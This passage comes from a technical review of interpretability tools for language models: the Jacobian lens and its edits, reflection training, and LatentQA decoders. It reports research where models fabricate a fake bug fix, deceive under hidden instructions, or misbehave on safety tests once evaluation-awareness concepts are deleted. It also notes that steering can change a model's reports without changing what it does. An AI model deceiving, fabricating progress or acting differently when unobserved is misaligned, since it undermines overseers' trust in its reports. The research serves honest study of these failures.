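The test design puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage. Every concept being tested differs from the model's output, so a lens that predicts the output well tends to score badly. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and associations, but the next token in those tests was a line break or a full stop. Belrose and colleagues built it to show how a prediction develops, and it remains the best of the three lenses for that purpose. The objection that it skips intermediate steps applies to using it to find those steps.

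The deletion test also somewhat favours the Jacobian lens, because the lens's vectors come from measured effects on the output. The exchange test is more demanding because the model must produce the specific answer that follows from the new concept.

Independent results partly agree. *JLence* measured how often each lens's top word matched the model's own prediction. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens did at least as well as the Jacobian lens. At layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens matched 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%.

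*JLence* also shows that the Jacobian lens can reveal an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, the Jacobian lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model and placed "Paris" among its top five words from layer 7. The logit lens did not rank "Paris" highly until about layer 22. But this prompt is a weak test of two-step reasoning, because the Eiffel Tower is closely associated with Paris.

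### Writing with a token's vector

A token's lens vector, $v$, is its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is the dot product of $v$ with the activation. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to an activation changes the token's score by $v^\top\delta$ on average, to first order. Among changes of equal length, one along $v$ therefore has the largest average effect. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) derives this from the fact that the average of many gradients is the gradient of the average.

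To steer towards a word, Gurnee and colleagues add a multiple of its lens vector to the activation. To ablate the word, they remove the activation's component along that vector. Their third edit exchanges one concept for another. Given a source token with vector $v_s$ and a target token with vector $v_t$, they place the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$ and use its pseudoinverse to find how much of each the activation contains:

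$$c = V^{+}h = (c_s,\ c_t), \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. For example, take

$$v_s = (1,0,0), \qquad v_t = (0.6,0.8,0), \qquad h = (2.3,0.4,5)$$

The coordinates are (2, 0.5), because

$$2\,(1,0,0) + 0.5\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (2.3,0.4,0)$$

Exchanging them gives

$$0.5\,(1,0,0) + 2\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (1.7,1.6,0)$$

The third component lies outside the plane of the two vectors, so the edit does not change it, and the new activation is (1.7, 1.6, 5).

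The dot products of $h$ with the two vectors are 2.3 and 1.7, which differ from these coordinates. The second is large mostly because $v_t$ overlaps with $v_s$, and the pseudoinverse accounts for this overlap. In this example, exchanging the coordinates also swaps the two dot products exactly, because both vectors have length 1. This would not generally happen with vectors of different lengths.

The formula simplifies to

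$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

An exchange is therefore a steering edit along the fixed direction $v_t - v_s$, with a strength that depends on the activation (here, 1.5). The edit does nothing if the activation contains equal amounts of both concepts, and pushes towards the source if it contains more of the target.

The inverted logit lens also gave a fixed direction, but its pseudoinverse had to produce the requested scores for the whole vocabulary at once, which was usually impossible. An exchange can be exact because it sets only two coordinates, but it can still affect other tokens. If a third token had the lens vector (0, 1, 0), its dot product with the activation would rise from 0.4 to 1.6.

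On the legs prompt, exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6".

### The J-space

There are more lens vectors than dimensions in an activation, and together they may span the whole space. Almost any activation is then some combination of lens vectors, so being such a combination tells us little. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. They define the J-space as the set of points that one can build from a small number $k$ of lens vectors with no negative weights:

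$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

The set $S$ can contain any choice of tokens, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space is a union of cones, one for each possible choice of tokens. Despite its name, it is not a subspace, because the sum of two points in it can require more than $k$ vectors.

An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder of the activation is its non-J-space component. Finding the exact nearest point requires searching an enormous number of token combinations, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. If the vocabulary contained only the two tokens in the example above and $k$ were 2, the J-space component of (2.3, 0.4, 5) would be (2.3, 0.4, 0), which accounts for about 18% of the activation's squared length.

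For the real model, $k$ was the number of lens vectors added before the next one improved the reconstruction less than a vector from a random set of the same size would. The median $k$ in the middle layers was about 25. Several vectors can describe one concept, so $k$ does not count separate concepts. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what random directions explained.

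A direction that accounts for little of the variation can still have a large influence. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variation, because averaging selects for effect rather than variance. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space resembles the global workspace proposed in a theory of human consciousness, a limited store whose contents many mental processes can use. They base this argument on their intervention experiments rather than on the definition of the J-space.

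### What the lens can miss

The vocabulary limits which concepts the lens can name. In one transcript involving blackmail, the lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", and for photosynthesis it showed "phot". A list of words also doesn't show how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without showing that the model represents eight as the number of legs a spider has.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the lens to words that span several tokens with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that end just before the word. They averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and adjusted for how activations normally vary. This lens showed "blackmail" as a whole word. Its accuracy stayed roughly constant for concepts of one to four tokens, while the accuracy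 of the Jacobian lens fell sharply as concepts got longer. However, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Both lenses fit activations to the words that follow them, which suggests that this kind of objective causes the skipping.

The lens is also limited by its first-order approximation. A Jacobian predicts the effect of small changes around one activation, whereas the lens multiplies the entire activation by an average over many contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* notes that the range over which a Jacobian is accurate shrinks where the function curves sharply. Ostrow and colleagues also compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models and found that the average can look quite unlike any individual Jacobian. A high score for "spider" therefore shows that the activation tends to promote that word across many contexts,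 but testing whether it does so on a given prompt requires an intervention.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words yet, or contain such content in a form the averaged matrix cannot decode. In *JLence*, small text samples made the early readouts noisier and a larger sample from Wikipedia visibly improved them, so estimation error probably adds to the noise in smaller replications.

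### How the fitting text changes the readout

Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the text used for averaging and found no meaningful improvement. He and colleagues asked whether the choice of language changes what the lens shows. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses to English, Chinese and German text and applied them to the same activations, using 90 prompts to compare English with German and 80 for every other comparison. They also tested ridge lenses, which are regression maps related to the tuned lens, but not the tuned lens itself. These are the shares of prompts on which two lenses gave different top words, with 100 fitting texts per lens:

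| Model | Lenses compared | Layer 21 or 22 | Layer 24 or 26 | Layer 26 or 28 | Layer 29 or 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese Jacobian | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two English Jacobian | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Two Chinese Jacobian | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese Jacobian | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German Jacobian | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
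| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese ridge | 91% | 94% | 78% | 24% |

The earlier layer in each column heading is for Qwen and the later one is for Ministral. Refitting a lens to different text in the same language barely changed its top words, so the differences on Ministral cannot be due to sampling noise. Tripling the number of texts on Qwen made little difference to the Jacobian results.

Different words need not mean different concepts. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed the Chinese word for London. To detect such cases, He and colleagues developed Sparse Readout Prism, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. Each token's row $w$ becomes an average row $\mu$ plus a few shared features $d_i$ and a remainder $r$, so its score splits into matching parts:

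$$\tilde h^\top w = \tilde h^\top\mu + \sum_i z_i\,\tilde h^\top d_i + \tilde h^\top r$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the activation after the lens has transformed it, and $z_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in the token's row. Words with related meanings can share features, even across languages. The split is approximate unless it includes the remainder. Across six models, the features alone reproduced the difference between two tokens' scores with the right sign and less than 50% error in 72% to 81% of cases.

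At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top words on 51% of prompts, but the same feature contributed most to the top word's score on 75% of prompts. Across all tested layers, when the top words differed, the top contributing feature still matched in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. So the lenses' top words often shared part of their meaning even when the words differed.

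On 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts, the most common script across the tested layers was Latin with the lens fitted to English text and Chinese with the lens fitted to Chinese text. English intermediate readouts are therefore weaker evidence that a model thinks in English. Gurnee and colleagues report a case where exchanging English lens vectors changes a Chinese answer, which shows that the model uses those directions. But a lens fitted to Chinese text might attach Chinese words to much the same directions, so the experiment does not establish that the underlying representation is English.

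## What Jacobian-lens edits change and what they leave unchanged

Editing an activation tests whether the model uses the information the Jacobian lens decodes from it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues mostly swapped the lens vectors of two concepts, typically at every token position and over a range of middle layers. These edits often changed the model's reasoning and what it reported, but left some closely related behaviour unchanged.

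### Changing an unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues tested edits like the one from "spider" to "ant" on 50 factual questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For each question, they replaced the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. They counted an edit as successful if the model's top prediction became the answer that follows from the new concept. Edits succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

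The edit could also work because the vectors for the intermediate concepts overlap with those for the answers. If "spider" overlaps with "8" and "ant" with "6", exchanging the animals also partly exchanges the answers. To test this, the researchers exchanged the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two edits worked. If the concept exchange worked only through this overlap, it should start working at the same depth as the answer exchange. On Sonnet 4.5, it took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

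This check gave a different result on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes the replication in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. On two-step questions, exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. If the vector for "Paris" is roughly the vector for "France" plus a general "capital city" direction, the model can add two clues without working through an intermediate step. He still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, because this kind of overlap between vectors would have made the two edits about equally effective there.

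Some of the other edits are harder to explain by overlap. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The edit changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme, as expected if the model plans the rhyme and then writes towards it. Nanda's multilingual edits worked on Qwen, but he could not replicate the poetry or arithmetic results. He says the cause may be errors in his experiments or the weaker model.

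### Editing one position at a time

Gurnee and colleagues edited every position at once, so their two-step results don't show where in the prompt the model uses the intermediate concept. *MicroLens* edits a single layer and position of Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. One test used prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the city's token, the Jacobian lens typically shows the state among its top five words from layer 7 of 34. Replacing the state with another at that token produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. For cities outside the United States, replacing the country worked in 98% of pairs. Random edits never worked. Both kinds of replacement added the new concept at four times the strength of the old one.

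The lens also shows "Texas" at the last token from layer 23, shortly before the model answers. Replacing the state at that token produced the new capital in at most 8% of the American pairs, and replacing the country did so in at most 22% of the others. On the Dallas question, the edited model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". So although the lens shows the same word at both tokens, the model seems to work out the capital from the state at the city's token. The same direction at the last token behaves more like a candidate answer.

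Whether an edit changes the answer also depends on the layer. Replacing the entire activation at the city's token with the one from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24. From layer 25, only replacing the last token's activation did, because by then it already contained the necessary information about the city.

*MicroLens* also tested four simpler tasks. Each edit added the new word at twice the old word's strength. Using Jacobian-lens vectors to replace a country at its own token gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs, and using them to replace a product gave the new product's maker for 45%. Logit-lens vectors worked for 2% and 16% of pairs at the same layers. For antonyms and English–French translation, neither lens's vectors worked for more than 7% of pairs at any layer, although copying the whole activation worked for at least 80%.

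The difference seems to depend on whether the Jacobian lens can read a word at its own token. The lens ranked country names first or second from layer 1, but at layer 4 it ranked the antonym and translation words only about 200th. Words with more dictionary senses tended to rank worse. A word like "flat" may have no consistent effect for the lens to detect until the context settles its meaning, and by then an edit can be too late. The lens did not rank "comfortable" among its top five words until layer 23, after the last token had already read from it. Checking that the lens shows a word at its own token is therefore useful before trying to replace that word.

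### One exchange, many questions

If different parts of a model share one representation of France, the same edit should change its answers to many questions about France. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the research, reports that an edit that exchanged "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. Anthropic concludes that all four answers come from the same representation.

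The full experiment by Gurnee and colleagues covered countries, months, animals and number words. They used four kinds of question for each category and 12 exchanges per kind, for 192 trials in all. The answer implied by the new concept ranked first in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101 (53%).

Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present, as measured by the cosine similarity between the unedited activation and the concept's lens vector. Countries had the highest similarity and the most reliable edits, while number words had the lowest similarity and poor results. Perhaps the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the lens vectors miss. The exchange itself may also contribute, since it barely changes an activation in which both concepts' lens vectors are only weakly present.

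A successful edit should also leave other concepts unchanged. *JLence* tested this by applying the exchange of France for China to a question about Germany's capital. On Qwen2.5-7B, "Beijing" stayed at a probability of about 0.5%. On Gemma-2-9b-it, it rose to 72% and replaced "Berlin", which had been the answer at 58%. The edit also affected Germany on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where "Berlin" fell from 48% to below 1%. In these two models, the exchange seems to have replaced something that European countries share. The Gemma edit would have looked like the best of the three if only the questions about France had been counted.

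### Changing what a model reports

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories and then name it. When the model had settled on soccer, swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" made it name rugby. When they repeated the swap with random targets outside the model's ten most likely answers, the target moved into the top five in 88% of trials.

Such a result follows partly from the definition of a lens vector as a direction that promotes a word. The researchers therefore also built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before the model responded to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each concept vector with 16 lens vectors and called the approximation its J-space part. This part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept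 vector's variance.

They did something similar for the intermediate concepts in 90 two-step questions, where 25 lens vectors accounted for about 10–15% of the variance. Then they repeated the exchanges using each part separately:

| Experiment | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, with J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item (target in top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
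| Two-step questions (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

For the last column, the relevant lens coordinates were held at their values from an unedited run, so that later layers could not write the new concept into the J-space. This removed most of the remainder's effect. The remainder therefore seems to influence the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

In the naming experiment, the comparison between the parts also depends on the size of the edits. Gurnee and colleagues made every edit the same size, but a part with 6–7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the concept vector's length. Equalising the sizes makes that part nearly four times as strong relative to the remainder as it was originally. The 59% and 5% therefore measure the effects of equally large edits, not how much each part contributes in a normal run.

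A related experiment suggests that scale is not the whole explanation. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added a concept's vector while the model read the user's message. With the vector for "lightning", the model reported lightning when asked to identify the thought, but did not write the word earlier in its response. The J-space part of the concept's vector produced such reports almost as often as the lens vectors did, while the rest of the vector produced few, even at several times the strength.

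Some attention heads have weights that strongly transmit lens vectors from one position to another. Disabling the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that do this most strongly cut the rate at which the model reported implanted concepts from 54% to 9%, while disabling randomly chosen heads had no such effect. On ordinary text, disabling the selected heads changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

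### Behaviour that does not follow the edit

The clearest separation between reports and behaviour comes from eight passages in various languages. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 several tasks that depend on the language of a passage, and exchanged the true language for another one. This is what happened with a Spanish passage when they exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Normal response | Response after the exchange |
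|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, answers to the direct questions changed to match the edit in nearly every trial, but the edit had little effect on continuation or detection. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, so a researcher could not tell from the readout which tasks depended on the name.

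The edits covered only the question's tokens. The activations at the passage's tokens were unchanged, so any information they held about Spanish was still available to the model through attention as it continued the text. The experiment shows that the concept edited at the question's tokens doesn't control the continuation, but it doesn't rule out that an edit at the passage's tokens would.

In *JLence*, swapping Spanish for French changed the reported language on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9b, but also turned the continuation into fluent French. *JLence* attributes the difference from the Claude results to model size, since the models it tested were much smaller. Differences in how each project placed and scaled its edits could also matter.

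Gurnee and colleagues found a similar separation when they asked the model to continue text wrapped at a fixed width, which requires tracking line length. They swapped the lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties, and the model still broke lines in the same places. When they asked for the number of characters instead, the same edit changed the answer from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the number's first letter, it changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across 11 passages.

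The line-breaking result is weaker evidence than the language result because number words hardly appeared in the lens when the model was only continuing the text. The edit had little to exchange, so it may have been too small to have an effect. The experiment does show that the model can track line length without a count that is readable with the lens, and that the count becomes readable when the model is asked about it.

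These results mean that a change in what a steered model reports is poor evidence of a change in what it does. Suppose a developer wants a model to continue a Spanish passage in French, uses a Jacobian-lens edit to exchange the two languages, and checks the edit by asking which language the passage is in. The model answers "French" but would still continue the passage in Spanish. Similarly, an edit could change how a model describes its goals without changing the behaviour those goals were supposed to explain.

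Other directions may control the behaviour instead. Srivastav changed a model's output language using a direction chosen to separate English from Chinese text, rather than to promote the name of a language.

### Deleting the active concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also deleted the whole active part of the J-space. At each position, across a range of layers, they found the ten most active lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They exempted the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not simply prevent the model from writing its answer. They varied the ablation's strength by changing how many layers they edited.

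The strongest version of the edit reduced Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions from near-perfect to almost zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less. It remained fluent but tended to lose details that depend on an overall understanding of the passage, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of a botanist.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested ablation on 14 tasks. Even the strongest ablation barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, picking the odd one out, or finding an answer within a passage. Performance fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on multi-step questions, analogies, translation, summarisation, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets. They conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning and that more automatic processing can happen without it.

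The ablation might interfere with open-ended generation as well as reasoning. In the unaffected tasks, the model classifies something, chooses from options or copies a span of text, whereas in the badly affected ones it has to produce its own answer. The badly affected tasks include TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, but not multiple-choice questions testing factual knowledge. Comparing the same questions with and without answer options would help to separate the two effects.

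The effect on mathematics supports the reasoning account more directly. Ablation reduced performance on word problems much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered immediately. Written steps may replace intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations. On Gemma-3-4B-it, however, *MicroLens* found that the correct answer is often readable before the model writes any reasoning. Among questions the model answered correctly, the Jacobian lens ranked the answer first at that point for 92% of single-fact questions, 43% of two-fact questions and 5% of puzzles about ordering objects. *MicroLens* did not edit these early answers, so it's unclear whether they influence the written reasoning or the final answer.

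*JLence* did not find the selective effect of ablation in the smaller models it tested. On Gemma-2-9b-it, deleting the same 40 J-space directions at every position reduced multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while deleting random directions reduced it by 31.8%. Deleting random directions reduced the abilities that *JLence* classes as automatic by 42.9%, compared with 17.4% for the J-space directions. In the original experiment, by contrast, the deleted directions varied by position. Deleting the most active directions for each input did not selectively impair reasoning in the two Qwen models either.

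The damage from random deletion is odd, because forty directions are only about 1% of Gemma's 3,584 dimensions and removing random ones should normally do little harm. The Gemma comparison is therefore hard to interpret, but it does not support the claim that J-space ablation is selective.

Nanda expects errors in the lens vectors to harm edits more than readouts. Deleting an imperfect vector removes only part of the concept. Subtracting a larger multiple can remove more, but it also pushes the activation along the vector's incorrect component.

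Nanda's own experiments illustrate the problem. On ambiguous sentences, his lens for Qwen showed Chinese tokens with meanings such as "what does it mean". Subtracting their vectors made the model less likely to recognise puns, continue rhymes or respond to a hint about wordplay. For example, when someone remarked that a boiled egg every morning is "hard to beat", the edited model praised eggs as a breakfast food. Deleting the vectors or subtracting them at only one position had little effect. Nanda calls these results preliminary, partly because he chose the prompts by hand and steering can cause damage to the model that is hard to rule out.

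An edit's effect is also harder to measure in experiments that judge it by long generated responses. Gurnee and colleagues report that deleting concepts related to evaluation, such as "fake" and "fictional", made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in some runs of a safety test where it otherwise behaved well. Nanda points out that deleting a word's vector can also stop the model from writing that word, and what a model has written affects what it does next. He still expects the edit to have a real effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

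### Counterfactual reflection training

Training can also change the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of things it could say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to comment. They call the method based on this idea counterfactual reflection training.

The training data came from 10,000 tasks in environments that Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. Haiku 4.5 started each task, was stopped partway, and then received a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection of two to four paragraphs, guided by 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. The training examples omitted the principles, and the model was trained to reproduce only the reflection, so it saw no examples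 of better behaviour in the tasks themselves.

Gurnee and colleagues evaluated the model with two tests, neither of which asked it to reflect. In the fabrication test, they placed it in 27 long transcripts where an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead, then asked it for a progress report. In the deception test, they gave it 100 professional roles with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as by suppressing safety problems. A language model scored the responses for dishonesty from 0 to 1. The researchers then deleted lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection that had become more active after training, using 176 words for the fabrication test and 63 for the deception test.

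| Model | Fabrication score | Deception score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Original, with vectors deleted | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Reflection-trained, with vectors deleted | 0.22 | 0.23 |

On the fabrication test, the deletion removed nearly all the improvement without affecting the original model. On the deception test, it also made the original model more dishonest, so the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. Most of the benefit of training must therefore have come from something other than those 63 vectors.

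Even the fabrication result may partly reflect a change in the model's ability to word an admission. The trained model improved mainly by admitting that the bug was fake, and the concepts that became more active included "honestly", "truth" and "transparent". Deleting the vectors for these concepts might make an admission harder to express, as well as making the model less inclined to give one.

Nanda likes the method but considers its success weak evidence for the J-space in particular, since other theories of how language models work could also have suggested the method. Gurnee and colleagues do not yet know how widely the method generalises, or whether it can instil anything more specific than a tendency to consider ethical principles.

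## LatentQA: a decoder that answers questions and steers by gradient

A decoder that writes sentences could show how concepts relate, which a lens's list of words doesn't. The first decoders of this kind needed no training, because a language model can already describe text in its prompt. Researchers only had to put an activation where the text would normally go.

### Describing activations with an untrained model

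In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) copied an activation from one prompt into another prompt designed to draw out a particular kind of information. For example, to find out what the activation at "States" contains in a passage about the United States, they could run the model on "The largest city in x", replace the activation at "x" with the one from "States", and see what the model wrote next. Pal and colleagues had copied activations in a similar way to predict later tokens.

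The method can show how a model builds up the meaning of a name. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", activations from the first two layers of the chat model Vicuna 13B produced a description of Wales. Activations from layer 5 produced a description of the title held by the wife of the Prince of Wales, and those from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself.

Patchscopes was significantly more accurate than a linear probe on six of 12 sets of facts and less accurate on one. The scoring favoured Patchscopes, because its answer counted if it appeared within 20 tokens for any choice of layer to patch into, while the probe had a single guess. Some of the information may also have come from the decoding model rather than the activation. An activation that only identifies the United States is enough to produce "New York City" if the model's later layers can supply the rest.

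Patchscopes can also correct some reasoning errors. To answer "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", a model must first identify Microsoft. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the activation from the end of the company's description into the position just before the description, so that the model could process it as the company's name. They tested this on 46 questions whose two steps Vicuna could answer separately. Accuracy rose from 19.57% to 50%, though a question counted as correct if patching between any pair of layers gave the right answer.

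In *SelfIE*, Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) inserted activations from Llama-2-70B-Chat into a prompt that asks the same model to summarise a message. Models tend to continue whatever they have started writing, so the activation may account for only the first two words of a description such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To detect this, Chen and colleagues measured how much the activation raised the probability of each word. In a separate test, the model chose between two possible states of an object in a text game and was right about 60% to 80% of the time, similar to a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

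To edit the model, Chen and colleagues looked for an activation $v$ whose description matched the idea they wanted, then adjusted the weights of one layer to move its output towards $v$. In one test, prompts told the model to value humans above aliens. Before the edit, the model prioritised humans in all 100 test scenarios. After two updates to layer 6, it treated the two equally in 96 of them. With randomly chosen activations instead, it still prioritised humans in 95.

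### Training a decoder to answer questions

These methods can be unreliable because a model that hasn't been trained to read activations has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore proposed training a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, a task they call LatentQA. They published a later version, *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026), at the machine-learning conference ICLR.

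Each training example starts with a control, an instruction that gives the target model an unusual goal or persona, such as "Imagine you are a pirate." An ordinary message follows, such as "What color is the sky?" The decoder receives the target model's activations from this conversation, along with the question "How will the assistant speak?", and has to answer "Like a pirate".

If the decoder always received the control's activations, it could copy the word "pirate" from them, so in many examples it receives only the activations from the ordinary message. These can still contain information about pirates, because the target model's attention carries information forward from the control. Other examples include the control's activations or those of the reply, so that the decoder learns to handle different inputs.

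The questions concern future output because Pan and colleagues want to detect a tendency before it appears in the text. For example, a developer could check whether the model is about to flatter a user. Most ordinary prompts lead to ordinary replies, so the controls vary the replies enough to give the decoder something to predict.

OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the questions and answers. It also wrote the conversations, because it followed the controls more reliably than the target model. The correct answers therefore describe what a model that obeyed the control would do, which may differ from what the target model would do. The full dataset has 16,732 examples: 4,670 based on goals, 3,359 on personas, and 8,703 on information given in the prompt.

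The decoder begins as a copy of the target model, which in the main experiments is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Pan and colleagues take activations from layer 15 of the target, typically at about 50 token positions, and insert them at layer 0 of the decoder, in place of the activations for a row of dummy tokens. The question follows as normal text. They then train the decoder to minimise

$$L(H) = -\log p_\phi(a \mid H, q)$$

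where $H$ is the set of activations, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the correct answer and $\phi$ is the decoder's parameters. Only a low-rank adapter (LoRA) changes during training. This is a set of small matrices added to the decoder's weights, which otherwise stay fixed.

Pan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of layers to choose where to read activations and where to insert them. Reading from layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 gave a loss of 1.013 on new examples, compared with 1.017 when they inserted at layer 7 instead. Reading from layer 0 and inserting at layer 30 gave the worst result, 1.564. They suggest that middle layers contain the richest information about meaning, and that inserting activations early leaves the decoder more layers to process them.

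### Reading personas and facts

One test measured whether the decoder could identify a hidden persona. A system prompt told Llama to pretend to be one of 25 famous people or fictional characters, none of whom appeared in the training data. The decoder received only activations from the user's messages and answered questions such as what the assistant is best known for. GPT-4 then used these answers to choose a persona from the list. In a harder version, all 25 personas were scientists.

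LatentQA identified 100% of the personas on the easy list and 92% on the hard one. On the hard list, it beat SelfIE by 77.3 percentage points and GPT-4 by 18.7. On the easy list, it beat GPT-4 by only 2.7 points. The comparison with SelfIE is better evidence that training the decoder helps, because both methods read activations. GPT-4 read the conversation without the hidden prompt, whereas the activations could contain the persona's name from that prompt.

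That also limits what the test shows about the decoder's ability to predict behaviour. A decoder that only detects a name in the system prompt would do just as well as one that detects which persona the model has adopted. A prompt that mentions Marie Curie but tells the model to act as Charles Darwin would help distinguish the two.

The other test used questions about facts, such as the sport an athlete plays. The decoder received activations from a phrase that mentions the subject. Pan and colleagues ran Patchscopes again on Llama 3 for comparison, but took the probe results from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on the older GPT-J-6B. The table also includes the original Patchscopes results on GPT-J.

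| Fact | Linear probe, GPT-J | Patchscopes, GPT-J | Patchscopes, Llama 3 | LatentQA, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Position an athlete plays | 75.9% | 72.2% | 51% | 65.2% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 53.8% | 46.3% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company that makes a product | 58.9% | 63.2% | 28% | 71.5% |
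| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 18.4% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

LatentQA beat the probes by an average of 32.2 points and the new Patchscopes run by 38.2. The lead over the probes is hard to interpret because the target models differ and some probes had fewer than 40 examples for both training and testing. Patchscopes averaged 52.5% in its original test and 32.2% in the new one, so its performance evidently depends heavily on the setup. LatentQA still beat Patchscopes' original results on five of the six tasks.

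As with Patchscopes, the decoder may supply some of the facts itself. It is a copy of Llama 3, so once an activation identifies LeBron James, the decoder can recall that he plays basketball. High accuracy on these questions shows that the decoder can identify the subject and answer a new kind of question about it, but not that the activation contains the fact.

The decoder reads activations more accurately when the models are larger. With a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama as both target and decoder, accuracy was 30% on the easy personas and 12% on the hard ones, compared with 96% and 88% at 3 billion parameters. More training data also lowered the loss on new examples. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder may invent answers and that training on three types of control may not give it enough variety. Barez and colleagues also question how well the learned mapping generalises.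 Later question-answering decoders include *Activation Oracles* (2025), which uses more varied training data, and *Predictive Concept Decoders*, which compresses activations into a short list of concepts before answering.

### Steering by gradient

The decoder's loss measures how far an activation is from producing a given answer, and the whole calculation is differentiable. A researcher can therefore keep the decoder fixed, choose an answer, and use the gradient of the loss to change the activations:

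$$H \leftarrow H - \eta\,\nabla_H L(H)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. This gradient depends on the prompt's activations, the question and the answer, whereas an inverted lens uses a fixed direction for each word.

Optimising the activations separately for every prompt would be slow. In practice, Pan and colleagues send the gradient further back, into a low-rank adapter attached to layers 0 to 15 of the target model. If $\theta$ is the adapter's parameters, the chain rule gives the update

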